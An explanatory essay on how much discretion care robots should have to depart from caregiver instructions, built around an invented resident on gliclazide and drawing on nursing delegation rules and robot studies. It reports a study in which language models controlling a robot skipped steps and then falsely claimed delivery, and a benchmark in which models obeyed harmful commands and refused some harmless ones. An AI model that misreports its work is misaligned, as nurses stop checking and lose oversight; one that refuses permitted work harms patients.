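# How much discretion care robots should have to depart from caregiver instructions

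## The conflicts a care robot faces and the choices open to it

A care robot helps care for patients or older people by fetching, reminding, monitoring, guiding or lifting. Care robots work in hospitals, care homes and private homes. Much of the interest in them comes from a lack of staff. The World Health Organization put the global shortage of nurses at about 5.8 million in 2023, as Kim, Windle and colleagues note in *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)* (2026). The robots take instructions from patients and from caregivers, meaning anyone responsible for the patient's care, whether a clinician, a care worker or a relative. These instructions can conflict with each other or with what seems good for the patient. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how much discretion the robot has to do something other than what a human told it to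 do.

Mrs Novak, an invented resident of a care home, is 82 and has type 2 diabetes and mild memory loss. A robot brings her medicines and snacks and gives her reminders. One evening she skips dinner. At eight o'clock the robot brings her blood pressure tablet, and she pushes it away. Then she asks the robot for sweets, which her care plan rules out. The last item on the robot's schedule is gliclazide, a diabetes medicine that lowers blood sugar. Her doctor meant her to take it with dinner.

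The gliclazide is the dangerous one because it can push blood sugar too low (hypoglycaemia, below 4 mmol/L). According to NHS Lothian's *What is Gliclazide?* (2022), this happens more often when people miss a meal. HealthHub, a Singaporean health information site, tells patients to take it immediately before a meal and not to miss or delay meals afterwards. People with low blood sugar may feel sweaty, shaky or hungry, and without treatment they can become confused and pass out. The treatment is fast-acting sugar, such as four jelly babies or a glass of fruit juice. She might want something sweet tonight just because she likes sweets, or her wish could be a symptom if an earlier dose of gliclazide is still working. In that case, the sweets that the care plan forbids could be what she needs.

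### Three sources of direction

A standing order is an instruction given in advance that holds until someone changes it. (In US hospital law, the term is narrower and covers only orders that let staff start a treatment when a patient meets set criteria.) The instructions for Mrs Novak's two tablets and the rule about sweets are all standing orders. The people who wrote them knew her medical history, but they wrote before this evening and could not allow for an untouched dinner.

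Patient requests, including refusals, conflict with those orders twice in one evening. Care staff seem to expect such conflicts. For *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) interviewed five caregivers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest, who imagined both staff and residents telling a robot what to do. Four of them wanted it to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought a staff member would have to double-check that each meal matched the resident's diet. Another recalled a resident who had asked for somebody to kill her, and assumed a robot would not comply. Most conflicts are milder. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that must choose whether to repeat a balance test that went wrong, when the caregiver may want a valid measurement and the patient may be too tired to try again.

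A hierarchy of instructions would settle some of these conflicts, but not whether to give the gliclazide. The doctor's order is at or near the top of any ranking, and nobody has contradicted it. The order is doubtful because of a fact about the evening, which brings in a third source of direction, the patient's apparent welfare.

It is only apparent because the robot has to infer it from partial evidence. The robot may have a camera image of a full plate, a log of the tablets it has delivered, and whatever Mrs Novak says. Her daughter may have brought cake at five without the robot knowing. The physical signs of low blood sugar are also unreliable. *Personalised Approach to the Management of Older People with Type 2 Diabetes* warns that the confusion or agitation it causes can pass for ageing or cognitive impairment, and *Practical Considerations in the Management of Frail Older People with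 Diabetes* adds that clinicians may misdiagnose it as dementia. Mrs Novak already has memory loss on her record, so a muddled answer from her at nine in the evening would not seem unusual. Severe low blood sugar, below 3 mmol/L, is not rare. *Revolutionizing Hypoglycemia Management in Long-Term Care* cites an American study in which about one in four long-term care residents with type 2 diabetes had it each year.

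How serious a skipped dinner is also depends on which tablet is in the tray. Gliclazide is a sulfonylurea, a class that *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* lists among the most common causes of low blood sugar from medication, while several newer diabetes drugs carry less risk. A robot whose schedule lists only "diabetes tablet, evening" lacks the information it needs to judge the danger.

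Inferring what a person wants is no easier. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical resident, Mohammed, who has respiratory problems and depression and misses smoking. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. When the robot offers chewing gum and he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette, but Paster and colleagues concede that the bag might hold a phone.

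Even with perfect information, people disagree about what is good for a patient. In *Management of Diabetes in Nursing Homes*, Domínguez-Navarro, López-Fernández and Picardo-García (2025) interviewed 18 nurses in Cádiz, Spain. Eight favoured letting residents with diabetes have foods that a strict diet forbids, for the sake of their mood and quality of life, and four wanted the strict diet. One of the eight described a 102-year-old woman whose nephew brings her cream buns once a month. She eats them, and the staff bring her blood sugar down afterwards. A relative quoted in *Diabetes-Related Topics in an Online Forum for Caregivers* made a similar trade-off, deciding that her mother should have cola if it gave her "a 5 star day instead of a 3 star day". The *Guideline for the Management of Diabetes Mellitus in the Elderly in China* (2024) also leans towards leniency, on the grounds that overly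 strict diets do little for blood sugar in older patients and may leave them malnourished. Both the rule against sweets in Mrs Novak's care plan and her own view of her welfare are therefore defensible.

### Five grades of discretion

A robot given a doubtful instruction has more options than obeying or refusing. The table lists five grades of response, each with an example of what the robot could do that evening. The examples are only illustrations, and some may be bad decisions.

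| Grade | Example from Mrs Novak's evening |
|---|---|
| Carry out | The robot brings the blood pressure tablet at eight, as scheduled. |
| Carry out and report | It brings the tablet and, when she pushes it away, sends the care worker a message that she has not taken it. |
| Pause and ask | It keeps the gliclazide in its tray and asks the nurse on duty whether to bring it, since Mrs Novak has not eaten. |
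| Decline and report | It tells Mrs Novak that it will not bring the sweets, and tells the care worker that she asked. |
| Do something that was not ordered | It brings her a glass of fruit juice because she has eaten nothing and looks shaky. |

A grade describes the robot's response to one particular instruction. When two instructions conflict, the same act can follow one and depart from the other. A robot that fetched the sweets, for example, would be obeying Mrs Novak but departing from her care plan. The specification "This robot always does as it is told" is therefore incomplete unless it states whose instructions the robot follows.

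Withholding an ordered action and starting an unordered one carry different risks. If the robot keeps the gliclazide in its tray for ten minutes while a nurse decides, the nurse can still send it on, but giving a resident juice is harder to undo. Some residents are allowed only thickened liquids, a restriction that came up in Stegner and Mutlu's interviews, and ordinary juice could enter the lungs of a resident who has trouble swallowing. An unordered action also skips the step at which a clinician would have caught such a restriction. This is a reason to set a higher bar for starting an action than for withholding one, though not an absolute one, because some unordered actions are easy to undo. Sorell and Draper, in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), see no objection to a home robot that detects a flood, shuts off the water and then asks the householder what to do next.

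Withholding a dose is safer only if the robot then asks or tells someone about it. Suppose the robot keeps the gliclazide and tells nobody. Mrs Novak goes to bed on an empty stomach, possibly with an earlier dose still acting. The nurses in Cádiz described meal timetables that already leave about 13 hours between the last meal and breakfast, and said that low blood sugar is hard to spot at night because the resident is asleep. On their timetable, someone who missed dinner and slept through the late snack would go without food from five in the afternoon until at least nine in the morning. The missed dose matters too, and staff cannot simply make it up later, since the NHS tells patients in *What gliclazide is for* never to take two doses to replace one they missed. Because doing nothing can also harm the resident, the two middle grades pair withholding with a question or a report. Escalation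 means passing the decision to a human who has the authority to make it.

### Autonomy, benefit, harm and capacity

Medical ethics has older names for these pressures. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, which is the purpose of the juice. Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm the patient, which is the reason for withholding the gliclazide. Sorell and Draper define autonomy as "being able to set goals in life and choose means", and Mrs Novak exercises it when she pushes the tablet away.

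Sorell and Draper put autonomy above safety. They argue that nobody stops middle-aged people from taking small risks, and older people are no less adult, so anyone who wants to treat them differently must justify it. If an older person would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let them, and they should be able to switch off its reminders about the frame. Safety comes first only when there is a threat of serious harm. By that standard, Mrs Novak could probably have her sweets, while a drop in blood sugar that might leave her unconscious would count as serious. Whether refusing her tablet also counts depends on her file, because American diabetes standards set individual blood pressure goals for older adults, as Patient Care Online (2025) reports.

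But their framework is for people who live in their own homes with nearly all their mental faculties, and it fits less well in a care home, where staff are responsible for what residents swallow. Other people also rank the values less firmly. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports that when researchers tried the framework on older adults and their caregivers in several countries, participants agreed that autonomy came first except where safety was at risk. That exception is vague enough to cover many of the cases in which autonomy would otherwise come first. Zhong and Schmiedel also describe a study of a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. The medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, whereas the caregivers thought that watching was part of their duty.

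All of this assumes that the patient can decide. Decision-making capacity is a person's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when they must make it. It can differ between decisions, so Mrs Novak may be able to choose a sweet but not to weigh the risks of stopping a medicine. Her memory loss alone does not show that she lacks capacity. As Sorell and Draper observe, plenty of younger people are forgetful and nobody takes away their right to decide. Low blood sugar, however, could make her lose capacity for an hour and then regain it.

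A robot is badly placed to judge whether a user's wish is competent. Sorell and Draper argue that if a user tells a lifting robot to drop him from a balcony, it should refuse even if his wish is competent, because the robot could not normally tell. The argument works when the possible harm is death. If it also covered requests for sweets, the robot could refuse almost anything an old person asked for because she might be confused.

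### From a spoken request to a plan of action

Care robots increasingly receive instructions through a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, including commands that other software can run. In the simplest arrangement, described in *The use of the social robot NAO in medical settings*, a doctor speaks to a small humanoid robot, one program transcribes the speech, and ChatGPT turns the transcript into a list of actions and spoken lines for the robot to perform.

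Kim and colleagues built a more elaborate version on a wheeled robot with two arms and tried it in an empty hospital room. They typed a request to deliver the medication bottle to the patient and described it as a white bottle on the cabinet. A main model matched the request to one of five tasks. A second model followed a plain-English description of that task, calling one robot function at a time (drive to the room centre, locate the bottle, lower the arm) and reading the result before choosing the next. The delivery took 19 calls. Because these instructions are plain text, staff can edit them to change the robot's behaviour or limit which requests it obeys. Under one instruction, only a clinician may request patient monitoring, and the model must decline if a patient asks.

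A model may not follow a rule even when it is written down. Kim and colleagues ran the delivery ten times with each of three models. One model completed it every time, one nine times and one six times. In all five failures, the model skipped steps and then reported that it had delivered the bottle. In one, the robot had opened its gripper before reaching the table. For a robot working at the grade "carry out and report", a false report is worse than none, because the nurse who reads it will stop checking on the delivery.

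### The case against obedience and the case against judgement

A robot that follows its orders exactly is predictable, and if something goes wrong, staff can see who wrote the prescription. But orders contain mistakes, and good orders go out of date. A fully obedient robot would bring Mrs Novak her gliclazide on schedule even if her dinner sat uneaten beside her, which any care worker would notice. It would be odd to expect less of a robot given the same tasks. Nurses have a professional duty to question an order that looks wrong, and guide dogs learn to refuse a command that would walk their handler into traffic, which roboticists call intelligent disobedience.

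The opposite worry is at least as serious. A robot that judges for itself can be wrong, as it would be about Mohammed's bag if there were a phone inside. It can also be right about the medical facts and still be paternalistic, overruling an adult on a matter that is hers to decide. It holds no licence and cannot be held accountable, so if it decides badly, the family may find that no person made the decision. Paster and colleagues, who favour robots that disobey intelligently, admit that their scheme leaves designers to decide when disobedience is right and gives no explicit guidance for cases like Mrs Novak's, where several users want different things.

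Both failures already appear in tests. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room. On average, the models responded unethically to 54.4% of harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of harmless ones. Excessive obedience was more common, but many of the harmful instructions were obviously harmful, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an emergency alarm. The order for gliclazide looks routine, so a model that refused every harmful command in the test might still deliver the tablet.

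## What care robots in hospitals and care homes decide today

Hospital robots today have far less discretion than the simulated robot that Nakao and Takemoto had language models control. They choose a route, steer around people and wait for lifts. Staff decide what the robots carry, to whom and when, or agree on a rule for this in advance. Care homes use robots that talk more, but a caregiver or a fixed programme usually chooses the activity there too.

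### Hospital delivery robots

The TUG, a robot attached to a medicine cart, has been in hospitals for well over a decade. In a study summarised in *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, pharmacy staff called the robot, entered its stops in order and loaded it, and nurses unloaded it on the wards. It carried most medicines, but not controlled drugs or anything a patient needed immediately. The average time an order spent in the pharmacy fell by 29.6%.

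The hospital left out the riskiest medicines, so the robot had no decisions to make about them. It also had a nurse give patients the medicines from the cart, and the nurse could still hold back a tablet if a patient hadn't eaten dinner. Mrs Novak's robot brings the gliclazide straight to her, which removes that check unless the care home replaces it.

Staff don't have to start each TUG trip by hand. When Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center acquired three TUGs, it planned to run two on a regular schedule and keep the third for one-off requests. Aethon, the TUG's maker, has since linked its robots to Oracle's inventory software, so that picking an item from stock can summon a robot, according to its parent company, ST Engineering. Aethon (2024) also launched a newer robot for medicines and specimens, Zena RX. One customer, University Health, told the company that it relies on 23 Aethon robots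 to move heavy carts.

Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper, works in more than 25 American hospitals. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, began rolling out a second version in August 2026, seven months after Serve Robotics, a maker of sidewalk delivery robots, bought the company (The Robot Report, *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0*, 2026). The companies report more than 1.25 million deliveries (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

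The fullest account of what starts Moxi on a task is an older report, *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020), which describes pilots in three Texas hospitals. The American Nurses Association produced it with Diligent, so its favourable verdict deserves some caution, but its task lists are specific. Managers and clinical staff on each unit chose the tasks with Diligent, whose engineers then programmed them.

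| What set the robot off | What Moxi did |
|---|---|
| A set time in the day or night shift | Took away bags of soiled linen left outside patients' rooms |
| A newly cleaned room | Brought an admission kit |
| Stock below its minimum at 7:30 in the morning | Collected the missing items about an hour after an automatic email requested them |
| A patient's recorded fall risk rising to moderate or high | Brought slippers and a fall-risk bracelet |
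| Any change in a patient's recorded fall risk | Scanned the sign outside the door to see whether it matched the record |

None of these triggers requires Moxi to assess a patient. Checking the fall-risk sign comes closest, and it seems to have been useful. Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* that one pilot site reached full agreement between signs and records. But the robot checks the sign against the record, so if someone has entered the wrong fall risk, it will treat that entry as correct.

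Diligent Robotics (2026) says that Moxi 2.0 "can resolve more situations independently". The situations it describes are crowded hallways, lift doors and shifting foot traffic. Hospitals should therefore read "autonomy" in such an announcement as freedom of movement, not freedom to question an order.

Patients can also direct a hospital robot if their choices are narrow enough. Warmbein and Sehn (2025) spent seven months on a nuclear medicine ward in Munich, where patients made requests by pressing buttons in a phone app. Requests for water, towels, cool packs and toothbrushes went straight to a robot with four refrigerated drawers. Everything else, including reports of pain, went to a nurse or service assistant.

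The robot therefore never had to decide whether a request was safe, because the hospital had already judged four items safe. This was easy on that ward because the patients were stable and had come for planned treatment. Juice and biscuits are not safe for every care home resident, so a care home would need a separate menu for each resident and someone to keep the menus up to date.

### How much help the robots need

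Even a robot with no discretion over its instructions creates work for staff. The nurses who liked the TUG's reliability disliked having to sort and store medicines, which technicians used to do, and power or cart faults sometimes put the robots out of service. In Munich, fire doors confined the robot to one of the ward's two corridors. For most of the study, its operators stayed on site during its working hours, and in the last month they stepped in only in emergencies.

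Warmbein and Sehn found no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they felt. Their evidence is limited because they studied one ward and 18 staff, and observed one nurse per shift. Low demand may also partly explain the result. Patients made 657 requests through the app in six months, fewer than four a day, and only some of those were for the robot.

Hospitals and makers report much larger savings. Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits Moxi with more than 40,000 deliveries and 16,000 hours of staff time saved, or 24 minutes per delivery. In Агентство «Москва»'s *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026), Moscow's deputy mayor reported that six robots in two hospitals had saved nearly 3,000 hours over about 4,600 deliveries, or 39 minutes each, in a pilot that began in March 2026. Yet the robots covered only about 2,040 kilometres,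 or under 450 metres per delivery, which a person walks in six or seven minutes. Perhaps the city counted waiting time and return trips, but the 39-minute figure is hard to accept without knowing how it was calculated.

It is also unclear whether such totals subtract the time people spend on the robot. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, tried to account for that time. They replayed 33,079 transport requests from a university hospital in Freiburg in a simulation with two robots, where a dispatch program assigned each request to a robot or a human porter. Every robot trip required someone to load the robot and someone to meet it at the other end, and trips carrying specimens or instruments also required cleaning afterwards.

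A program that tried to minimise delays, and allowed for the help the robots would need, still started 46% of its robot trips when every porter was busy, compared with 18% when it chose trips at random. Permitting a trip only when someone was free to help halved the calls on staff and reduced delays, mostly because fewer robots went out. Porters working without robots had the lowest average delay. The request times are real, but Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume the handling times and the share of urgent deliveries, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

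In these fleets, the dispatch software decides when to interrupt someone, which is a form of discretion. A robot that pauses to ask about a tablet would face the same problem. If the only nurse on duty is with another resident, a sensible question may go unanswered.

Staff reactions to a robot can vary even within one building. Siwek and Świetlicka describe a field study in which staff in one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and staff in another resented it, depending on workload and interruptions. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns against applying one hospital's results to another unless their workflows and resources are comparable.

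### Care homes and private homes

Robots in care homes mostly talk, play music and lead exercises. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots that residents and caregivers had used in care homes. The studies covered 12 kinds of robot, most often Pepper, which has wheels and a screen on its chest. None of the studies showed that a robot could take responsibility for care on its own.

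Some robots that seemed to converse independently were controlled by people. Zora, a small humanoid, could not hold a conversation by itself, so caregivers typed what it said, and they had to type quickly to keep the conversation going. A person elsewhere controlled the conversation of another robot, which greeted a man by name every day. He remarked that nobody else at the centre responded to him that way. Anyone using such studies to judge how well a robot handles residents' requests needs to know whether the robot or a person was answering.

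Caregivers also had to help the robots operate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, staff at one home moved a heavy Pepper robot long distances between residents' rooms because its remote control app was slow and it could not cross doorsteps unaided. An activity with Zora took two caregivers, one for the robot and one for the residents, in a sector where often only one is available. Staff in another study compared their robot to an extra patient with dementia.

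That last robot, a walking companion, produced the clearest conflict between a caregiver's judgement and a robot's instructions. Caregivers who took residents with dementia for group walks used to choose the route according to how people felt that day and adjust the pace as they went. The robot had a fixed route and speed and could not go outdoors, so the caregivers followed the robot. It had almost no discretion, and it restricted what the staff could do because it could not adapt to them. Much of the debate about discretion concerns machines that might overrule people instead.

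Pepper had a similar effect on recreation sessions in another study, where caregivers had to replace their own activities with its standard ones. But caregivers with less practice at running activities found that Pepper widened the range they could offer, and some who disliked demonstrating exercises in public were glad to let Zora do it. When staff at one home could design their own games for Pepper, they and the residents used those games more than the ones the researchers had made. This suggests the burden depends partly on who controls the programme, which a care home can negotiate before it buys a robot.

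In other cases, robots carried on when they should have stopped or called someone. One played songs that reminded a resident of traumatic events and kept playing them as she talked about her memories. Another resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, and the robot dismissed his concern, though telling a nurse would have required no medical knowledge. In a third home, a robot's wrong answers confused residents until a caregiver answered their questions herself and switched the robot from conversation to music, which she could do only because she was in the room.

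A robot that helps staff may not help residents. A robot that watched over residents at night reduced caregivers' fatigue, but its flashing eyes frightened some residents and disturbed their sleep.

Yuan and colleagues' review has two limits that matter for Mrs Novak. It covers studies published between 2006 and 2022, before language models became common in robots, and newer robots may well understand residents better. Its main database search also excluded papers containing words that begin with "medic", presumably to filter out surgery and other clinical uses. That search could easily have missed a study of a robot bringing medicine to residents, so the lack of such robots in the review is little evidence of how they perform.

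Lio, a Swiss care robot with a single arm on a wheeled base, can move objects as well as talk, which makes it more like the robot in Mrs Novak's home. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people living at home, has neither arms nor wheels. It can start a conversation or offer a reminder unprompted, so it mainly decides when to speak and whether to try again. This discretion is modest but still matters, as a Swiss nursing home study of therapy reminders illustrates.

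Researchers still use the Pepper robot. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met a Pepper that offers conversation and emotional support. Nearly all saw it as a valuable companion for easing loneliness, though many worried that it might talk down to people. Respess and colleagues want such robots to have explicit ethical rules for handling conflicting commands and for deciding when to dispense medicine that a patient has not requested. The pilot did not test these rules, which are planned for later machines.

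### Lifting aids and robots on trial

Robots that move a patient's body are further from routine use. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues (2022) asked 16 nurses and 8 patients and relatives about a robot arm, still in development, that would turn and hold bedridden people. The nurses worried most about safety and extra work. One feared the arm might break a bone if the patient's muscles resisted.

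That fear points to a difference between lifting and delivery. If Mrs Novak pushes away a tablet, the robot still has it in its tray. A person the robot is already turning may object only by stiffening, and the robot will hurt them if it treats the stiffness as a load to overcome. A lifting robot therefore needs permission to stop partway through an order, and a safe position to stop in, even if it has no other discretion.

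Trials of nursing robots on wards have so far been limited to safer tasks. National Taiwan University Hospital registered a trial with a planned enrolment of 160 people, running from April 2025 to March 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *AI-Assisted Smart Interactive Healthcare Robot*. The robot answers medical questions from a set that experts prepared, and the hospital uses it only for nursing tasks that "do not involve patient safety". The restriction is sensible, but even a successful trial would provide little evidence about how robots handle doubtful orders. Kim and colleagues' two-armed robot did handle a medicine bottle, but in an empty room, so the test did not include a patient who could refuse the medicine.

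Robots are still rare in some hospitals. Georgadarellis and colleagues watched nurses for 53 hours in a large New England medical centre, mostly in 2023, and saw so few robots in use that they shifted their study to the obstacles to using them. They listed 78, including noncompliant patients, shared supplies and staff fears of liability, and concluded that robots currently suit background and auxiliary work best. The Singapore hospital described in *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* had used robots only in limited pilots.

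### What health workers think of four types

The people who would work with these robots rate some types slightly higher than others. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed 298 people with health care experience in the United States, Mexico and Chile videos of four types: a robot that delivered supplies, one that helped patients into bed, one that measured vital signs and a wearable frame that helps people walk.

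Respondents expected the bed robot to be less useful at work than the delivery and vital-signs robots, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They also judged it less ethical than the delivery robot and the walking aid. The walking aid also touches the patient but received the highest ethical ratings, so physical contact alone cannot explain the bed robot's lower rating. One possible reason is that the walking aid supports a movement the patient is making, while the bed robot moves the patient. One respondent objected that someone has to watch the bed robot throughout, so it may not save any time.

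In their written answers, many respondents wanted caregivers to keep oversight and remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. Some asked who would take the blame if a robot delivered the wrong drugs or dropped a patient. Respondents in both groups were wary of robots in psychiatric and children's care, where patients may not understand what the machine is.

The survey recorded how people recruited online reacted to short videos, which left out most of the robots' working day. It did not ask whether a robot should ever refuse or question an instruction. Siwek and Świetlicka cite interviews in which caregivers were willing to give robots considerable autonomy in suitable tasks, as long as they themselves stayed involved at certain points. A caregiver can want both oversight and a robot that asks questions, and oversight may even require such a robot.

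### The missing record of departures

Delivery studies record trips, distances and minutes, while care home studies record moods, opinions and workload. None of these field studies counts how often a robot received an instruction that someone thought was wrong, or how often a patient and a caregiver told it to do different things. Such cases surely arise wherever robots serve patients, but they appear in the literature as anecdotes, like that of the resident worried about his dose.

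Short trials are part of the reason. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that few hospital robots have had long field tests, and its examples include a 125-day medicine delivery pilot and a two-and-a-half-month deployment. A standing order might not conflict dangerously with a patient's condition in that time, particularly if the trial excludes risky tasks.

The low number of reported departures is not evidence that obedience is safe or that robots should have more freedom. In most deployments the robot could not have departed from an instruction even if it had needed to, and a nurse may have corrected the problem without reporting it when she unloaded the cart. To find out which is right, hospitals would have to record the instruction, who objected to it, who made the decision and what happened to the patient, which their delivery logs leave out.

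## What nursing rules allow nurses and aides to decide

Hospitals have hardly any records of robots departing from instructions, but they have had rules for decades about when people may. Aides have less discretion than nurses, and nurses have specific duties when an order looks wrong. American regulators, courts and professional bodies have set out these limits in unusual detail. Their rules are a natural starting point for deciding how much discretion a care robot should have, because it does some of an aide's work, though the comparison doesn't hold in every respect.

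### What an aide may decide

In delegation, a licensed nurse transfers a task to another person but stays accountable for the patient. The *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), which the American Nurses Association (ANA) issued jointly with the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, describe how delegation should work where state law doesn't address it.

The guidelines separate delegation from assignment. An assignment is routine work that aides learn in basic training. A delegated task is outside the aide's usual role, and the aide needs extra training and a competence check to do it. Bringing Mrs Novak a biscuit would be an assignment for most aides, while giving her gliclazide would usually be a delegated task. Her robot does both on one round, so a single rule for all deliveries would be too coarse.

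Before delegating a task, a nurse checks five conditions, known as the five rights of delegation. The table applies them to Mrs Novak's gliclazide, with a human aide in the robot's place.

| Right | What the guidelines require | Mrs Novak's evening |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The employer's written policies or the aide's job description cover the activity. | The care home's policy allows aides to give tablets. |
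| Circumstance | The patient is stable. If that changes, the aide tells the nurse, who reassesses. | The aide reports the missed dinner before giving the tablet. |
| Person | The aide has the skills and knowledge for the task. | The aide knows that gliclazide goes with food. |
| Directions and communication | The nurse gives instructions specific to the patient, including what to report and when. The aide asks questions and agrees to do the task. | The nurse says to give it with dinner and to call if she does not eat. |
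| Supervision and evaluation | The nurse monitors the task, is ready to step in and follows up afterwards. | The aide can reach the nurse at eight o'clock, and the nurse checks on Mrs Novak later. |

Once the aide has accepted the task, they have almost no freedom in how to do it. The nurse should make sure the aide understands that they "cannot make any decisions or modifications" without consulting the nurse first. The nurse also may not delegate anything that requires clinical reasoning, nursing judgment or critical decision making. An aide who sees that Mrs Novak's plate is full must therefore ask the nurse before skipping the gliclazide, halving it or giving it at breakfast instead.

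Aides have more say over whether to take on a task. They should accept only what they have the training to do and feel comfortable doing, given the patient's condition that day. If they run into difficulty partway through, they must tell the nurse immediately, and they may not hand the task to someone else. Of the five grades of discretion, the guidelines allow an aide to carry out an order, report, ask or decline, but not to change the plan on their own initiative.

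These rules depend on a nurse being available. An aide who holds the tablet back while asking about it has not yet changed anything, but if nobody answers for two hours, the aide has in effect decided that Mrs Novak will take it late or not at all. The guidelines therefore make the nurse responsible for being available to answer questions, which is a staffing requirement as much as a rule about aides. A care home that gives a robot the same authority as an aide must also have a nurse available to answer the robot's questions.

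The Texas Board of Nursing's *Delegation Don'ts* goes further and names tasks. A registered nurse supervising care in an independent living setting may not delegate calculating a dose, giving an injection or giving the first dose of a medicine, although each has exceptions. The nurse also may not let an aide take medication orders by telephone. A care home could apply most of this list to a robot. It would stop Mrs Novak's robot from accepting a telephone order to double her gliclazide, and it would keep a person in the room the first time she took a new drug, before anyone knew how she would react.

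### What a nurse may start under a standing order

A standing order, in the narrow legal sense, lets a nurse in an American hospital treat a patient before any doctor has written an order for that patient.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve each order and review it regularly (CMS, 2020). The order must match nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. A doctor or other practitioner responsible for the patient must promptly sign it in the patient's record.

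An invented standing order for low blood sugar, using treatment steps that are common in diabetes care, shows how this works:

1. Doctors, senior nurses and pharmacists approve the order before anyone uses it.
2. It applies when a patient with diabetes has a measured blood sugar below 4 mmol/L, is awake and can swallow safely.
3. The nurse gives 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting sugar, such as a glass of fruit juice, and measures again after 15 minutes. If the reading is still below 4, the nurse repeats the treatment.
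4. If the patient becomes drowsy or cannot swallow, or if three rounds have not worked, the nurse calls a doctor urgently.
5. The nurse enters the order in the patient's record and the responsible doctor signs it. A doctor who thinks the treatment was unnecessary can decline to sign, and the record must show that.
6. At least once a year, the hospital checks whether the order still matches the guidelines and whether it has led to any avoidable harm.

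The nurse exercises some judgement here, but only at a few points. Comparing a reading with 4 mmol/L takes no judgement, but deciding whether a patient who seems a little vague can still swallow safely takes a good deal, and nurses are trained to make that sort of assessment. In *Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions of Participation*, the rule that introduced these conditions, CMS (2012) insisted that hospitals must not use standing orders to push staff into clinical decisions outside their scope of practice, meaning the activities their licence or role permits.

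Texas adds a requirement that would suit robots well. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Position Statements* reproduce the state's minimum contents for standing orders that cover patients no doctor has yet examined, and these orders should state when the person using them must contact the doctor immediately. Choosing among the treatments in a standing order counts as a nursing decision in Texas, but even a registered nurse may not use the order to exercise independent medical judgement.

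The federal regulations apply to hospitals, so they don't bind Mrs Novak's care home, but her doctor could still write a similar order for her. The robot would then be bringing her juice on the doctor's decision instead of its own initiative, and would only have to establish that the criteria apply. The gliclazide could work the same way. Doctors often tell nurses to withhold a medicine under stated conditions. If the robot were instructed to withhold the gliclazide when she has not eaten, and to tell the nurse, it could do so without departing from its orders.

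A standing order works only if someone has foreseen the problem and the robot can tell whether the criteria apply. The robot could read a patient's glucose level from a sensor, but to judge whether she can swallow, it would probably depend on her care plan, which might list her swallowing as normal when tonight she is too drowsy to drink. A robot's standing order should therefore use criteria the robot can measure and have it ask a person about the rest.

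Most people who commented on standing orders in the 2012 rule supported them, because treatment would start sooner and doctors would have more time for patients. CMS expected the change to save hospitals $90 million a year. One commenter objected that staff could get into legal difficulty for treating patients in good faith without a doctor's order. CMS replied that liability was outside the scope of the rule and that no hospital had to use standing orders. Some people still believe that regulators forbid standing orders, and the American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) was written to correct that belief.

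Federal rules forbid hospitals from restraining or secluding patients under a standing order. A hospital robot that blocked a doorway or held someone in bed whenever a sensor passed a threshold would come close to doing that.

### When a nurse doubts an order

ATrainCEU's nursing law course *TX* sets out Texas rule 217.11(1)(N), which applies when a nurse has reason to believe that an order is "inaccurate, non-efficacious or contraindicated", meaning that it contains a mistake, will not work or is unsafe for the patient. The nurse must consult the appropriate practitioner. If the nurse then decides not to give the medicine, they must notify whoever ordered it.

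The rule therefore combines two of the grades, pausing to ask and declining with a report. A nurse who withheld Mrs Novak's gliclazide without telling anyone would break it, even if withholding it was the right decision.

Washington's standard is similar. The Washington State Board of Nursing holds the nurse who carries out an order accountable for making sure that it is accurate, valid, properly authorised and not potentially harmful. If the nurse has any reason to doubt this, they must seek clarification and do whatever else the patient's safety requires. This applies even when the order arrives electronically or through an unlicensed person. By the same logic, a nurse who received a doctor's order through a robot would still have to check it.

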